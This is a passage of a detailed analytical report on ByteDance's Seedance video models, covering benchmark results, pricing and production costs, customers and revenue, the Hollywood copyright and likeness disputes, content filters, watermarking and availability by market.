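| Seedance 1.5 pro | 2.78 | 1000 |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.60 | 1094 |
| Kling 2.6 | 2.58 | 982 |

ByteDance's expert ratings and the vote-based scores both put Seedance 2.0 far ahead, which is good evidence that its lead in the spring was real and didn't come from ByteDance choosing convenient prompts. The two methods differ on Veo 3.1. ByteDance's experts rated it below Seedance 1.5 pro on average, but the vote-based scores imply that people would choose Veo over 1.5 pro about 63% of the time.

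The averages may weight the six qualities differently than viewers do. Three of the qualities concern sound, where 1.5 pro did well and Veo did badly. 1.5 pro came last of the six models on motion, which voters may care about most. ByteDance's prompts may also suit its own models. In either case, its benchmark is a better guide to large improvements than to small differences between companies.

### Academic tests

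*Code2Video-Compass* (2026), a narrower independent test, was built for language models that make videos by writing program code. For comparison, it also tested Seedance 2.5 on 60 tasks, of which 20 started from text, 20 from an image and 20 from a video.

Seedance 2.5 beat the average of the 18 language models but scored well below the best ones. It scored 0.795 for following instructions, while the language models averaged 0.754 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.946. It scored 3.217 for overall video quality, while the average was 3.149 and Claude scored 4.008. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 also beat Seedance on both measures. Seedance beat Claude on three of the benchmark's other measures. The result is weak evidence about films, because a benchmark for code-written video probably favours exact layouts, labels and timing. It does suggest that a good language model is a better choice than Seedance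 for precise animated diagrams.

Tests by competitors can be useful if the scoring is strict. In *LynnReal-Omni* (2026), the developers of a rival model generated 15-second clips at 720p with Seedance 2.0. They had the language model GPT-6 Astra read each prompt and write a list of conditions before it saw any video. Astra then judged every model's clip against the same list, without dropping or rewording any conditions. Seedance 2.0's six text-to-video scores ranged from 61.53 to 87.87 and averaged 79.39. The same test could be run on a later version, although a competitor chose the prompts and measures.

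The same developers left Seedance out of their image-to-video comparison because ByteDance's API blocked too many realistic pictures of people for a comparable test. *ProxyGenBench* (2026) instead gives a missing clip a score of zero, though it excludes settings that a model doesn't support. A model with strict filters could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on another even if its clips were equally good in both. ByteDance's own comparison, with its missing Sora and Veo clips, may have the same problem.

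*ProxyGenBench* is also the most relevant of these benchmarks to the professional features in 2.5. Each model gets a rough guide video, similar to a clay render, and must produce a finished scene with the same layout and movement. The test compares Seedance 2.5, Seedance 2.0, Kling 4.0, Wan 3.0 and MiniMax H3 on 32 criteria. One covers whether bodies move plausibly and objects have the right inertia, and another covers flicker and gradual changes in appearance. The test keeps only one clip per model for each case, so an unusually good or bad result is not averaged with other attempts.

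Automatic judges also add some noise. *SemComp-Bench* (2026) tests whether a video completes the task in its prompt, and a clip must meet four separate criteria to pass. An AI model judged each clip three times. For Seedance 2.0, the share of clips that passed had a standard deviation of 4.41 percentage points across the three rounds, even though the clips were the same. Averaging three rounds would reduce the uncertainty to about 2.5 points. If Seedance 3.0 beat Seedance 2.5 by three points on a test like this, the difference could be due to noise in the judging.

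Cost also limits these studies. *VGI-Bench* (2026), a test of visual intelligence in nine video models, used only half of its examples for each task because generating the videos was expensive. It came out in August and tested ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. The first of these benchmarks to include Seedance 2.5 came out in October, more than two months after that model's launch. If ByteDance releases 3.0 in late December and the delay is similar, the first academic results will arrive around March 2027.

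### The scores version 3.0 would have to beat

Seedance 3.0 would need more than 1541 points in text-to-video and more than 1510 in image-to-video to lead Arena's rankings as they stood on 1 December. Those thresholds are 54 and 15 points above Seedance 2.5's scores, respectively.

ByteDance's gains from one Seedance version to the next have varied widely. On Arena's December text-to-video board, 2.0 is 223 points ahead of 1.5 pro, which corresponds to winning 78% of comparisons, but 2.5 is only 7 points ahead of 2.0. If 3.0 gained 223 points on 2.5, it would score about 1710 and beat Google's model in nearly three out of four comparisons. If it gained 7, it would score 1494 and still be behind Kling 4.0.

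ByteDance picks its own version numbers, so a new whole number is not a reliable sign of an improvement as large as the one 2.0 brought. Large gains may also be harder now, because Seedance 2.5 is already close to the best, whereas 2.0 replaced a model that experts had rated last on motion. On Arena's text-to-video board, only 85 points separate the first model from the twelfth.

The score Seedance 3.0 has to beat may also rise before its release. On the December board, the original Gemini Omni Flash has 1511 points and version 1.2 has 1541, so Google has gained 30 points since May. Early scores can also change. Seedance 2.0 went from 1450 in April to 1457 in May as votes came in, and Gemini Omni Flash has lost 16 points since the summer. A 10-point lead in the first week after launch would therefore be weak evidence that Seedance 3.0 is better.

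If ByteDance publishes expert ratings for 3.0 and the test stays the same, the motion result can be compared with the 67.18% of clips that satisfied the raters. ByteDance Seed revised SeedVideoBench for version 2.0 and could do so again, in which case it would be fairer to compare 3.0 with whatever 2.5 scores on the new test.

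## Who uses Seedance, and what it costs and earns

Businesses reportedly bring in most of Seedance's revenue, and the best-documented of these customers are studios that make short dramas for phones. By September 2026, many of these studios were cutting costs, and ByteDance had started offering discounts. That gives the company a reason to launch a better model, a cheaper one, or both.

### Films and television series

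The director Jia Zhangke made a short film, *Jia Zhangke's Dance*, with Seedance 2.0 for Chinese New Year 2026. In the film, Jia talks with an AI version of himself, and the two revisit scenes from his earlier work. Both Jias are AI-generated, according to TechRadar's *The internet says Hollywood is cooked*. The reviewer liked the film but noticed an unreal sheen and some stilted conversation. Dao Insights' *Doubao and Jia Zhangke test AI filmmaking with Seedance 2.0 short film* describes the project as ByteDance's attempt to present Seedance as a tool for serious filmmakers.

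The film was online by 16 February, four days after the official launch and about nine days after the limited preview began. Jia probably had the model before the public did, which is another sign that ByteDance gives some filmmakers early access.

The October trial of Seedance 2.5 in 4K covered about twenty productions, and 钛媒体 reported that one of them, a major satellite television title, would air in November at the earliest. There is no confirmation that it did. On 17 November, DoNews described Seedance shots of a seal in *小城良方* and a mudslide in *早春晴朗*, two series then on air. Either could be the trial title, but this is a guess, and the makers would have had little time to use a model they got in late October. DoNews also reported that the German director Tom Tykwer is trying out 2.5 with live actors.

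### Short dramas, advertising and other customers

Chinese short dramas tell simple stories of revenge, rebirth or sudden wealth in brief episodes. China's broadcasting regulator counted nearly 550,000 new ones in the first ten months of 2026, more than 94% of them made with AI, according to 钛媒体's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们*. Teams of four or five people can make 80 episodes in five days. ByteDance also owns Hongguo, a free short-drama app with 168 million daily users in July, so it can earn money from both making and showing these dramas.

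The share of them that uses Seedance is less certain. 钛媒体's *别再管豆包收费了，Seedance正在疯狂吸金* cites media reports that about 95% of the industry uses it. According to 财联社's *火山引擎总裁澄清Seedance收入传闻* (2026), Tan Dai of Volcano Engine considers film and short drama a minor use of Seedance. He also named manufacturing, retail and education as markets, with uses such as multilingual product videos and industrial training films, but didn't say how much each field spends.

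Seedance's use in advertising is better documented. ByteDance's Kickart service makes a hundred advertisements from ten products and ten reference videos. Higgsfield, the American reseller, gets 70% of its revenue from advertising agencies, according to an August article in 钛媒体. By the end of June, customers outside China accounted for about half of Seedance 2.0's use, up from a third.

### List prices

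ByteDance charges by the token. Pika's price list gives the formula for Seedance 2.5:

$$\text{tokens} = \frac{\text{width} \times \text{height} \times \text{frames per second} \times \text{seconds}}{1{,}024}.$$

One second of video at 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames per second comes to 21,600 tokens. The divisor, 1,024, equals 4 × 16 × 16, the block of video that each latent position covers in Seedance 1.0. Seedance 2.5 may therefore still compress video by the same factors, though ByteDance could have kept the billing formula after changing the design.

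Seedance 2.0 cost 46 yuan per million tokens in March for requests without video input, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026). Version 2.5 started at 70 yuan, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称Seedance 2.5将于今日下午两点开放API公测* (2026). ByteDance also sells two cheaper models. 钛媒体's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.0 mini，API将于近期上线* put the price of 2.0 mini at about half that of 2.0. 杨 (2026) reported in *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 flash 视频模型* that 2.5 flash was twice as fast as 2.5 and about 34% cheaper.

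Editing has a lower rate per token but can cost more, because the source video also counts toward the token total. CometAPI, a reseller, gives BytePlus's price for a five-second 720p clip as $1.16 without video input and $1.24 to $4.84 with it. The highest price matches the tokens for 35 seconds of video, with five seconds of output and 30 of input.

Pika charges exactly 5% more than BytePlus for 720p. Its price list, which includes an offer that ended on 16 September, confirms the pre-launch rumour that Pika would get Seedance 2.5. The list doesn't show whether Pika had the model on launch day.

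### The cost of a finished minute

If a second of video costs $p$ and a share $u$ of the clips is usable, a finished minute costs

$$C = \frac{60\,p}{u}.$$

This assumes that editors use every good clip in full. The table gives list prices in yuan, with the last two columns rounded to the nearest ten.

| Model | One second at 720p | One minute if every clip is usable | One minute if a third are usable |
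|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mini | 0.50 | 30 | 90 |
| 2.0 | 0.99 | 60 | 180 |
| 2.5 flash | 0.99 | 60 | 180 |
| 2.5 | 1.51 | 90 | 270 |

BytePlus charges only for successful generations, which presumably means any run that returns a video, so a customer would still pay for a clip in which the actor's face changes.

钛媒体's November article says, without giving a source, that Seedance 2.0 raised the share of usable clips from 20% to 90%. At list price, that would cut the cost of a usable minute of 2.0 video from about 300 yuan to 66. The 90% is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's own tests, in which experts were satisfied with how well the picture followed the prompt in only 51% of clips. But makers of cheap dramas may accept clips that are merely adequate.

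The same article puts the usual cost of a realistic AI drama at 800 to 1,000 yuan per finished minute. One studio founder told 钛媒体 (*AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*) that he limits model costs to a third of a production's budget. At those costs, his limit would be 270 to 330 yuan per minute, enough for three or four attempts per clip with Seedance 2.5 or about five with 2.0.

*Hell Grind*, a 95-minute film that Higgsfield made with Seedance 2.0, cost far more. Higgsfield puts the budget at $500,000, including $400,000 for computing, and has published records of 115,446 generations. That is about $4,200 of computing and 1,215 generations per finished minute. The generation count may include still images and tests, since each character design had to pass ten trial generations before the team used it. One action scene in the middle of the film took 4,000 to 5,000 generations, while some later scenes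 took only ten or twenty. The team credited the drop to a working method it settled on only near the end, which suggests that a producer's skill can affect the total cost more than the price per second does.

Drafts also reduce the cost. A second of 480p video from Seedance 2.5 costs about 0.67 yuan, so three drafts and one 720p final would cost about 210 yuan per minute, instead of 270 for three attempts at 720p. The saving is much larger in 4K, which has nine times as many pixels as 720p. ByteDance may charge a different rate for 4K, but at the same price per token, three 4K attempts would cost about 2,450 yuan per minute, against 940 for three 480p drafts and one 4K final. By 18 November, Jimeng offered this option to its own users, and 爱范儿's *即梦 Seedance 2.5 大升级，AI 视频生成终于有了自己的 4K 生产线* (2026) recommended it to anyone on a tight budget.

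### The September discounts

The price cuts reported in September were negotiated discounts, and the list price may not have changed. An API reseller told 钛媒体 that Seedance 2.0 was available for as little as 55% of list price and Seedance 2.5 for 88%. The discount on 2.5 was for companies that spent nearly a million yuan a month. In the first half of the year, even very large customers had struggled to get any discount.

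The article also gives a retail price of 0.44 yuan per second for Seedance 2.0 but doesn't specify the resolution. The full list price for 480p is the same, so this may not be a discount.

The reseller blamed MiniMax's H3, which came out on the same day as Seedance 2.5. The September article puts the cost of H3, an open-weight model, at about 0.1 yuan per second. (The August article gives 0.8 yuan for MiniMax's API, which is about half of Seedance 2.5's price, not a twelfth as the article says.) A person close to ByteDance estimated that H3 had taken about 20% of customers, mostly smaller ones in advertising and 2D animation. Seedance kept its advantage in realistic people and complex motion. One drama company spent 150,000 yuan installing H3, then sometimes waited almost two hours for a clip, and decided to keep buying Seedance.

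Short-drama studios had also begun to run out of money. AI let them all produce more, but viewers didn't watch proportionally more, and only about 2% of Chinese short dramas become hits. Some studios were laying people off. Overseas, one producer's group made five dramas and earned only somewhat more than 100,000 yuan from them, although several passed 20 million views within two weeks.

These accounts come from a few mostly unnamed people, and a reseller has an interest in talking about discounts. But the accounts are consistent with each other, and ByteDance's release of 2.5 flash in November is what one would expect if its customers had become sensitive to price.

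### Revenue and the closure of Sora

In June, media reports put Seedance's annualized revenue at $2 billion. 第一财经's *火山引擎谭待：Seedance2.0收入没有传言那么高* (2026) describes rumours of more than a billion yuan a month, or 33 to 40 million yuan a day. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, the figures nearly match, so they may well come from the same estimate.

Tan Dai said on 23 June that all the circulating income figures were wrong and too high. He is in a position to know, but a supplier whose customers want discounts has some reason to play down its income. He gave no figure of his own, so his denial is consistent with annual income of $1.8 billion as well as $500 million.

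No strong source has since given a total to replace the rumour. In July, 凤凰网科技's *AI从业者：字节Seedance2.0毛利率或达90%* (2026) relayed a report that Tan had credited Seedance with more than half of Volcano Engine's revenue from selling access to models this year. That share shows Seedance's importance to the cloud business but not how much revenue it brings in. In September, the person close to ByteDance said Seedance's revenue had recently begun to fall.

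Estimates of the gross margin on Seedance 2.0 range from 70% to 90%. If the margin was 70% at list price, a second of 720p video cost ByteDance about 0.30 yuan to provide, and ByteDance would still earn a margin of about 45% on a customer paying 55% of list price. It could then afford the discounts, although gross margin normally excludes the cost of developing the model.

OpenAI announced in March that it would leave the same market by discontinuing the Sora app and API. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* cites reports that OpenAI had moved computing power to coding and business products. Sora's daily users had fallen from about a million to under 500,000, while the service cost an estimated $1 million a day. That is more than $2 per user per day, the price of about seven seconds of Seedance 2.0 video at the $0.30 per second that outside providers charged. Sora's app depended on people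 making videos for fun, whereas a drama studio can pass the cost of each clip on to its customers. ByteDance could still face the same problem in Doubao and Jimeng if many users there generate video without paying enough to cover the cost.

### Computing capacity

Three weeks after 2.0 launched, only internal teams and invited companies could use its API. The API for 2.5 opened sooner, on 7 August, a week after the app launch, according to 第一财经's *火山引擎上线Seedance 2.5 API服务* (2026). Scarce computing power or the copyright complaints about 2.0 may explain the early limits.

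第一财经 reported in June that ByteDance was in talks to buy at least 50,000 chips from the Chinese maker Iluvatar CoreX, mainly to run models rather than train them. Tan said that video and coding models don't compete for chips because they need different ones, and that Volcano Engine had found ways to use more low-end chips. He had an interest in reassuring customers, but a company badly short of capacity would be unlikely to discount 2.0 by 45% three months later, so ByteDance probably had room for more video generation by September.

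If version 3.0 needs more computation, it could use up that room quickly. A 30-second clip brings in twice as much as a 15-second one but could take nearly four times the computation. If 3.0 makes even longer clips, ByteDance may have to charge more per second or restrict access at first.

### Reasons to launch in December, or later

ByteDance has obvious reasons to release a stronger model. Its last flagship started at a list price 52% above its predecessor's, and a clear improvement could again justify a higher price. Google and Kuaishou now lead ByteDance in public votes, and MiniMax is preparing H3.1, which is expected to make longer clips. But many drama studios want cheaper video more than better video. ByteDance has only just given them 2.5 flash, and a new flagship might draw attention away from that model.

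The BytePlus name for Seedance 2.5 ends in 260628, which looks like the date 28 June 2026, though the number could refer to something else. If ByteDance fixed the version it later sold on that date, the model was ready five days after the June conference and 33 days before its launch. On the same schedule, a version of 3.0 due in late December would have been finished around the time of Lau's post, so a well-placed tester could have been using it by then.

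The commercial pressure began by September and will probably continue into 2027, so it gives no reason to expect a release in late December rather than January. ByteDance launched 2.0 five days before Chinese New Year and had Jia's film to show over the holiday. The next Chinese New Year is on 6 February 2027, so a launch in late January would suit a similar campaign.

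## Copyright and likeness complaints, and where Seedance can be used

A launch in China in late December would not necessarily make Seedance 3.0 available anywhere else. CapCut's American users got version 2.0 on 7 April 2026, 54 days after its official launch in China. That delay followed a copyright dispute with Hollywood. CapCut also left the United States off its launch list for version 2.5 and gave no reason.

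### From the Cruise and Pitt clip to the March pause

On 11 February 2026, a day before Seedance 2.0 officially launched, the filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a clip on X of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. He wrote that it came from "a 2 line prompt", according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026). Other users posted clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants. Fortune (2026) reported that Rhett Reese, who wrote the *Deadpool* films, responded on X, "It's likely over for us".

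Two organisations objected within days. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, complained about copyright. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused Seedance of using American works without permission "on a massive scale" and ByteDance of launching it "without meaningful safeguards". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the use of its members' voices and likenesses, according to a report carried by SpaceDaily.

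The studios then sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters, formal demands to stop that often come before a lawsuit. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) names Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures as senders. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was adding safeguards. By 16 February it had promised to block famous characters and deepfakes of celebrities, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI "clip art"* (2026).

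The MPA wasn't satisfied and sent ByteDance its own letter on 20 February, the first of its kind to a major AI company. It wrote that it needed "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance a week to confirm in writing which specific steps it had taken.

In March, the US senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. They called the promised safeguards "a delay tactic" and demanded that he shut the model down, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*. The two senators had no power to enforce the demand themselves.

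ByteDance paused the worldwide rollout in mid-March, a month after the model came out in China. The pause probably lasted less than two weeks, since by 25 March CapCut had opened the model to some paying users in seven countries and was adding more.

### Training on films

The letters and complaints raise three legal questions, and ByteDance could win on one and lose on another. One is whether ByteDance was legally allowed to train Seedance on the studios' films. Warner Bros. argued that ByteDance had trained Seedance on its material and called this "a deliberate design choice", while Disney described a "virtual smash-and-grab", according to ArcaMax.

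The studios' best evidence is the generated clips. A model that can produce Darth Vader from a line of text was almost certainly trained on images of him. This doesn't prove that ByteDance copied the films, because those images could have come from trailers, fan videos or photographs of toys.

ByteDance could also argue that training is lawful even on protected works. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", especially when the copier makes something very different from the original. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated ones was not. Other judges don't have to follow that ruling or extend it from books to video. If they did, the outcome for Seedance could depend on how ByteDance got its training videos, which it hasn't disclosed.

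ByteDance could also argue that it did the copying outside the United States, since US copyright law generally doesn't cover copying that takes place entirely abroad. If ByteDance collected its videos and trained the model in China or Singapore, the studios might have to challenge the training there, or base an American case on the clips that users in the United States make and watch.

### Generating protected characters

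The studios have a stronger case over the clips. Under US law, a distinctive character can have its own copyright protection, so a new scene with Spider-Man can infringe even if it copies no shot from any film. The studios can argue this without knowing how ByteDance trained the model, by comparing a clip with the character. The MPA's letter included examples of infringing clips. A ruling that training is fair use wouldn't help ByteDance much here, because it would not make every output lawful.

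AI companies usually reply that the user asked for Spider-Man and the company only supplied the tool. That argument would be more convincing if ByteDance had launched 2.0 with working filters, and it became weaker after the letters, because ByteDance then knew what its users were making. ByteDance publicly promised better filters in response, so it seems to have accepted at least some responsibility for the results. Some of these clips may be lawful parody, though, which a company can't easily tell apart from ordinary copying.

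### Faces and voices

Copyright doesn't cover a person's face or natural voice, so American performers rely mainly on the right of publicity, a set of state laws that limit the commercial use of someone's identity. If the Cruise and Pitt clip copies nothing from any film, the studios would have little to complain about, but the two actors would still have a grievance.

Actors sell their appearance and voice, so a convincing imitation competes with them for work. It can also show them doing things they would have refused to do. But free speech law protects a good deal of satire and fiction about real people, and an actor's objection doesn't always outweigh that protection. A short joke clip on X is easier to defend as free speech than an advertisement that imitates the same actor.

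Complaints about blended faces are harder to resolve. In November 2026, reports described Chinese AI dramas that blended real actors' faces into their characters. If a character has one actor's eyes and another's jaw, viewers may recognise both actors, but each would have trouble showing that the face is theirs. An agreement with film studios wouldn't solve this, since studios don't generally own the rights to their actors' faces.

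### The August agreement

ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 August, a little over two weeks after the launch of Seedance 2.5. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) describes it as a shared framework for keeping strong safeguards on Seedance and on Seedream, ByteDance's image model. The memorandum covers services such as TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina, as well as the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States.

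Rivkin, who had told ByteDance in February to stop at once, now praised months of "constructive engagement", and the announcement credited Seedance 2.5 with better protection of intellectual property. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that ByteDance also described the newer models as better protected. Both sides had reasons to present the safeguards as a success, so their statements are only moderate evidence that the filters work. Still, the MPA had been collecting infringing clips, and praising 2.5 would have been awkward if its members were still finding many of them.

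The announcement doesn't mention any payment, licence or promise not to sue, so it is closer to a truce than a settlement and leaves all three legal questions unresolved. ByteDance doesn't appear to have gained the right to train on the studios' films, and individual studios may have kept their claims. SAG-AFTRA didn't sign the announcement.

The most useful part of the agreement for Seedance 3.0 is the promise to keep working together "as the technology evolves". ByteDance now has people at the MPA to talk to before a launch, and the MPA has a reason to complain privately first. Launching 3.0 with weaker filters than 2.5 would put the agreement at risk, so ByteDance has a reason to test it for longer before releasing it abroad.

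### How the filters work

According to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026), the service blocks prompts and source material that violate its rules, then reviews the generated video before showing it to the user. The second check is important because the first might miss a prompt that never names Spider-Man but describes a boy in a red and blue suit who swings between buildings. The review should still catch the finished clip.

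No such filter is perfect, and users can try again. If a filter stops a share $q$ of attempts to generate a character, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

$$P = 1 - q^n.$$

With $q = 0.99$, a single attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, but 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. BytePlus charges only for successful generations, so a developer may pay nothing for blocked attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a user can learn from each refusal and a company can suspend an account after too many refusals. The example still explains why clips of famous characters can keep appearing online even if a filter works nearly every time.

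When CapCut launched 2.0, it also restricted making videos from pictures or clips that contain real faces. This prevents a user from uploading a photograph of a colleague and putting her in a scene. It wouldn't have stopped Robinson if he used only text, because the likenesses of Cruise and Pitt would then have come from the model's training data. Blocking such clips requires filtering prompts for names and descriptions, or comparing the faces in the finished video with those of known people.

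A face filter can also block too much, because software finds faces easily but has trouble telling a photograph of a real person from a realistic picture of an invented one. LynnReal-Omni left Seedance out of its image-to-video comparison because of the filter's refusals. This is one of the few outside observations of the filter, and it only covers pictures that were blocked. There seems to be no independent figure for how often celebrities or protected characters get through. CapCut says an outside company helped test its safeguards for Seedance 2.0, but its post gives no results.

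When BytePlus opened the Seedance 2.0 API in more than 100 countries, it banned realistic human faces as source material but gave approved business customers a library of more than 10,000 virtual people, The Decoder reported. It also has a process for using real people who have given their consent. Professional filmmakers need a process like this, since a director such as Tom Tykwer can't test Seedance with live actors if the service rejects every real face.

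The rules may have loosened somewhat for 2.5. CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) prohibits "the unauthorized use of likeness" but doesn't repeat the restriction on all real faces. CapCut may now allow real faces with permission, or the post may just omit the restriction.

The filters may also differ between services. In the spring, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* noted it was unclear whether CapCut's safeguards also covered clips made through other companies' API access. BytePlus applies its own filters to API customers, but CapCut can add a check in its app that a reseller doesn't have. ByteDance still controls the model itself, whereas users can run the open-weight MiniMax H3 without its maker's filters.

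### Watermarks, C2PA and labelling rules

CapCut marks Seedance videos in three ways. The simplest is a visible label identifying the clip as AI-made, which anyone with editing software can crop out or cover.

The C2PA standard attaches a signed record of origin to the file. The app calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the content changes, and combines it with a statement that AI made the video. It then signs the record with a private key. Other software can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the video has changed since. The signature is very hard to forge. However, a video can easily lose its record, for example when someone makes a screen recording of it, so a missing record is not evidence that a video is real.

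The third mark is an invisible watermark in the picture. Such watermarks are generally small changes that people don't notice but software can detect. CapCut says it can use the watermark to identify a clip even after someone has shared or altered it outside the app. It doesn't give a detection rate or say how much editing the watermark survives. It also presents the watermark as a tool for its own staff, so a newspaper with a suspicious clip might have to ask ByteDance to check it.

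Laws in China and the EU now require some labelling of AI-generated video. China's measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require a visible notice on the video and a hidden label in the file's metadata. A service can leave out the visible notice if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the video. The service must then keep a record for at least six months. The exception suits film and television studios, which wouldn't want a visible notice on their footage.

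Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark generated video so that machines can detect it. People who publish realistic deepfakes must disclose that the footage is artificial, though the duty is lighter for obviously creative or satirical work. Generators already on the market got a few extra months to add the marks. Seedance 2.5 launched two days before the deadline and may have qualified for the extra time, but a new model released in December probably wouldn't. ByteDance already marks CapCut videos in ways that seem designed for such rules, so the requirements are unlikely to delay Seedance 3.0 in Europe by much.

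### Where people can use 2.0 and 2.5

CapCut announced Seedance 2.0 market by market and 2.5 by region. Both launches were for paying users, and 2.5 was only for people over 16. The table shows when each version reached CapCut outside China.

| Market | Seedance 2.0, 2026 | Seedance 2.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam | By 25 March | Early August, as part of Asia |
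| Brazil | By 25 March | Early August, as part of South America |
| Mexico | By 25 March | Not listed |
| Middle East | From 25 March | Early August |
| Africa | From 25 March | Not listed |
| Europe | From 28 March | Early August |
| Japan | 31 March | Early August, as part of Asia |
| United States | 7 April | Not listed |

The regions are broad, so some countries in them may not have the model. CapCut may also have meant to include Mexico under "South America". But leaving out the United States looks deliberate, because CapCut announced in the same post that its new image model, Seedream 5.0 Pro, was available there. The MPA had complained about both product lines, so copyright alone doesn't easily explain why Americans got the image model and not the video model. ByteDance may have thought realistic videos of famous people were riskier than images.

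ByteDance's own publicity is confusing on this point. In ByteDance's *Dreamina Launches Seedance 2.5, the Tool of AI Video Generation* (2026), a press release issued from Los Angeles, the company announced a worldwide launch on Dreamina on 31 July. It added further down that availability could vary by market, so the release doesn't establish that Americans could use 2.5 on Dreamina. (It does confirm that Dreamina has a mode for videos of up to three minutes, separate from the standard 30-second limit.)

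American companies such as Cloudflare and Pika also offer access to Seedance. Runway promised subscribers to its Max plan unlimited use of Seedance 2.5 for a week from midnight Pacific time on 7 August. That was 3 p.m. in Beijing, less than an hour after IT之家's *字节 Seedance 2.5 视频模型 API 上线，原生支持 30 秒视频直出* (2026) reported that Volcano Engine had opened the API. Customers could qualify for Runway's offer from 3 August, so Runway probably knew the release date several days in advance.

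Several American companies sell Seedance 2.5, so it seems likely that at least some customers in the United States can use it, even though CapCut didn't include them in its launch. American companies don't always offer the model to Americans, though. Runway at first offered Seedance 2.0 only to accounts outside the United States, according to No Film School's *Seedance 2.0 is Now on Runway*.

### When version 3.0 could reach other countries

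The two most recent launches give very different estimates of when CapCut's American users will get 3.0. If it comes out in China between 21 and 31 December and repeats the 54-day delay of 2.0, they will get it between 13 and 23 February 2027. More than four months after the launch of 2.5, there was still no sign that CapCut had made it available in the United States. The same wait for 3.0 would last until at least late April.

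The long wait for 2.5 is better evidence of when 3.0 will reach the United States than the delay of 2.0, because it is more recent and continued after the agreement with the MPA. So CapCut is unlikely to offer 3.0 there in the first weeks after a Chinese launch. ByteDance might still skip 2.5 in the United States and introduce 3.0 instead, if it thinks the new model's safeguards are good enough.

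Americans would probably get 3.0 first through companies such as Runway or Pika. If the API again opens a week after the app launch, 3.0 would reach API customers between 28 December and 7 January, though resellers might again exclude American accounts at first. The wait could be equally short in Europe and much of Asia. CapCut began rolling out 2.5 there within about a week, and the dispute that delayed 2.0 has since calmed down.

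The Chinese government could also restrict access. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to leading Chinese AI models. ByteDance still launched Seedance 2.5 abroad at the end of that month and opened its API in August. A later rule could restrict 3.0, because a government that wants to keep its best technology at home would start with the newest models. That would be expensive for ByteDance, because much of Seedance's use is abroad. Limits on API access would affect American users most, because they would lose access through resellers and might still not have the model in CapCut.
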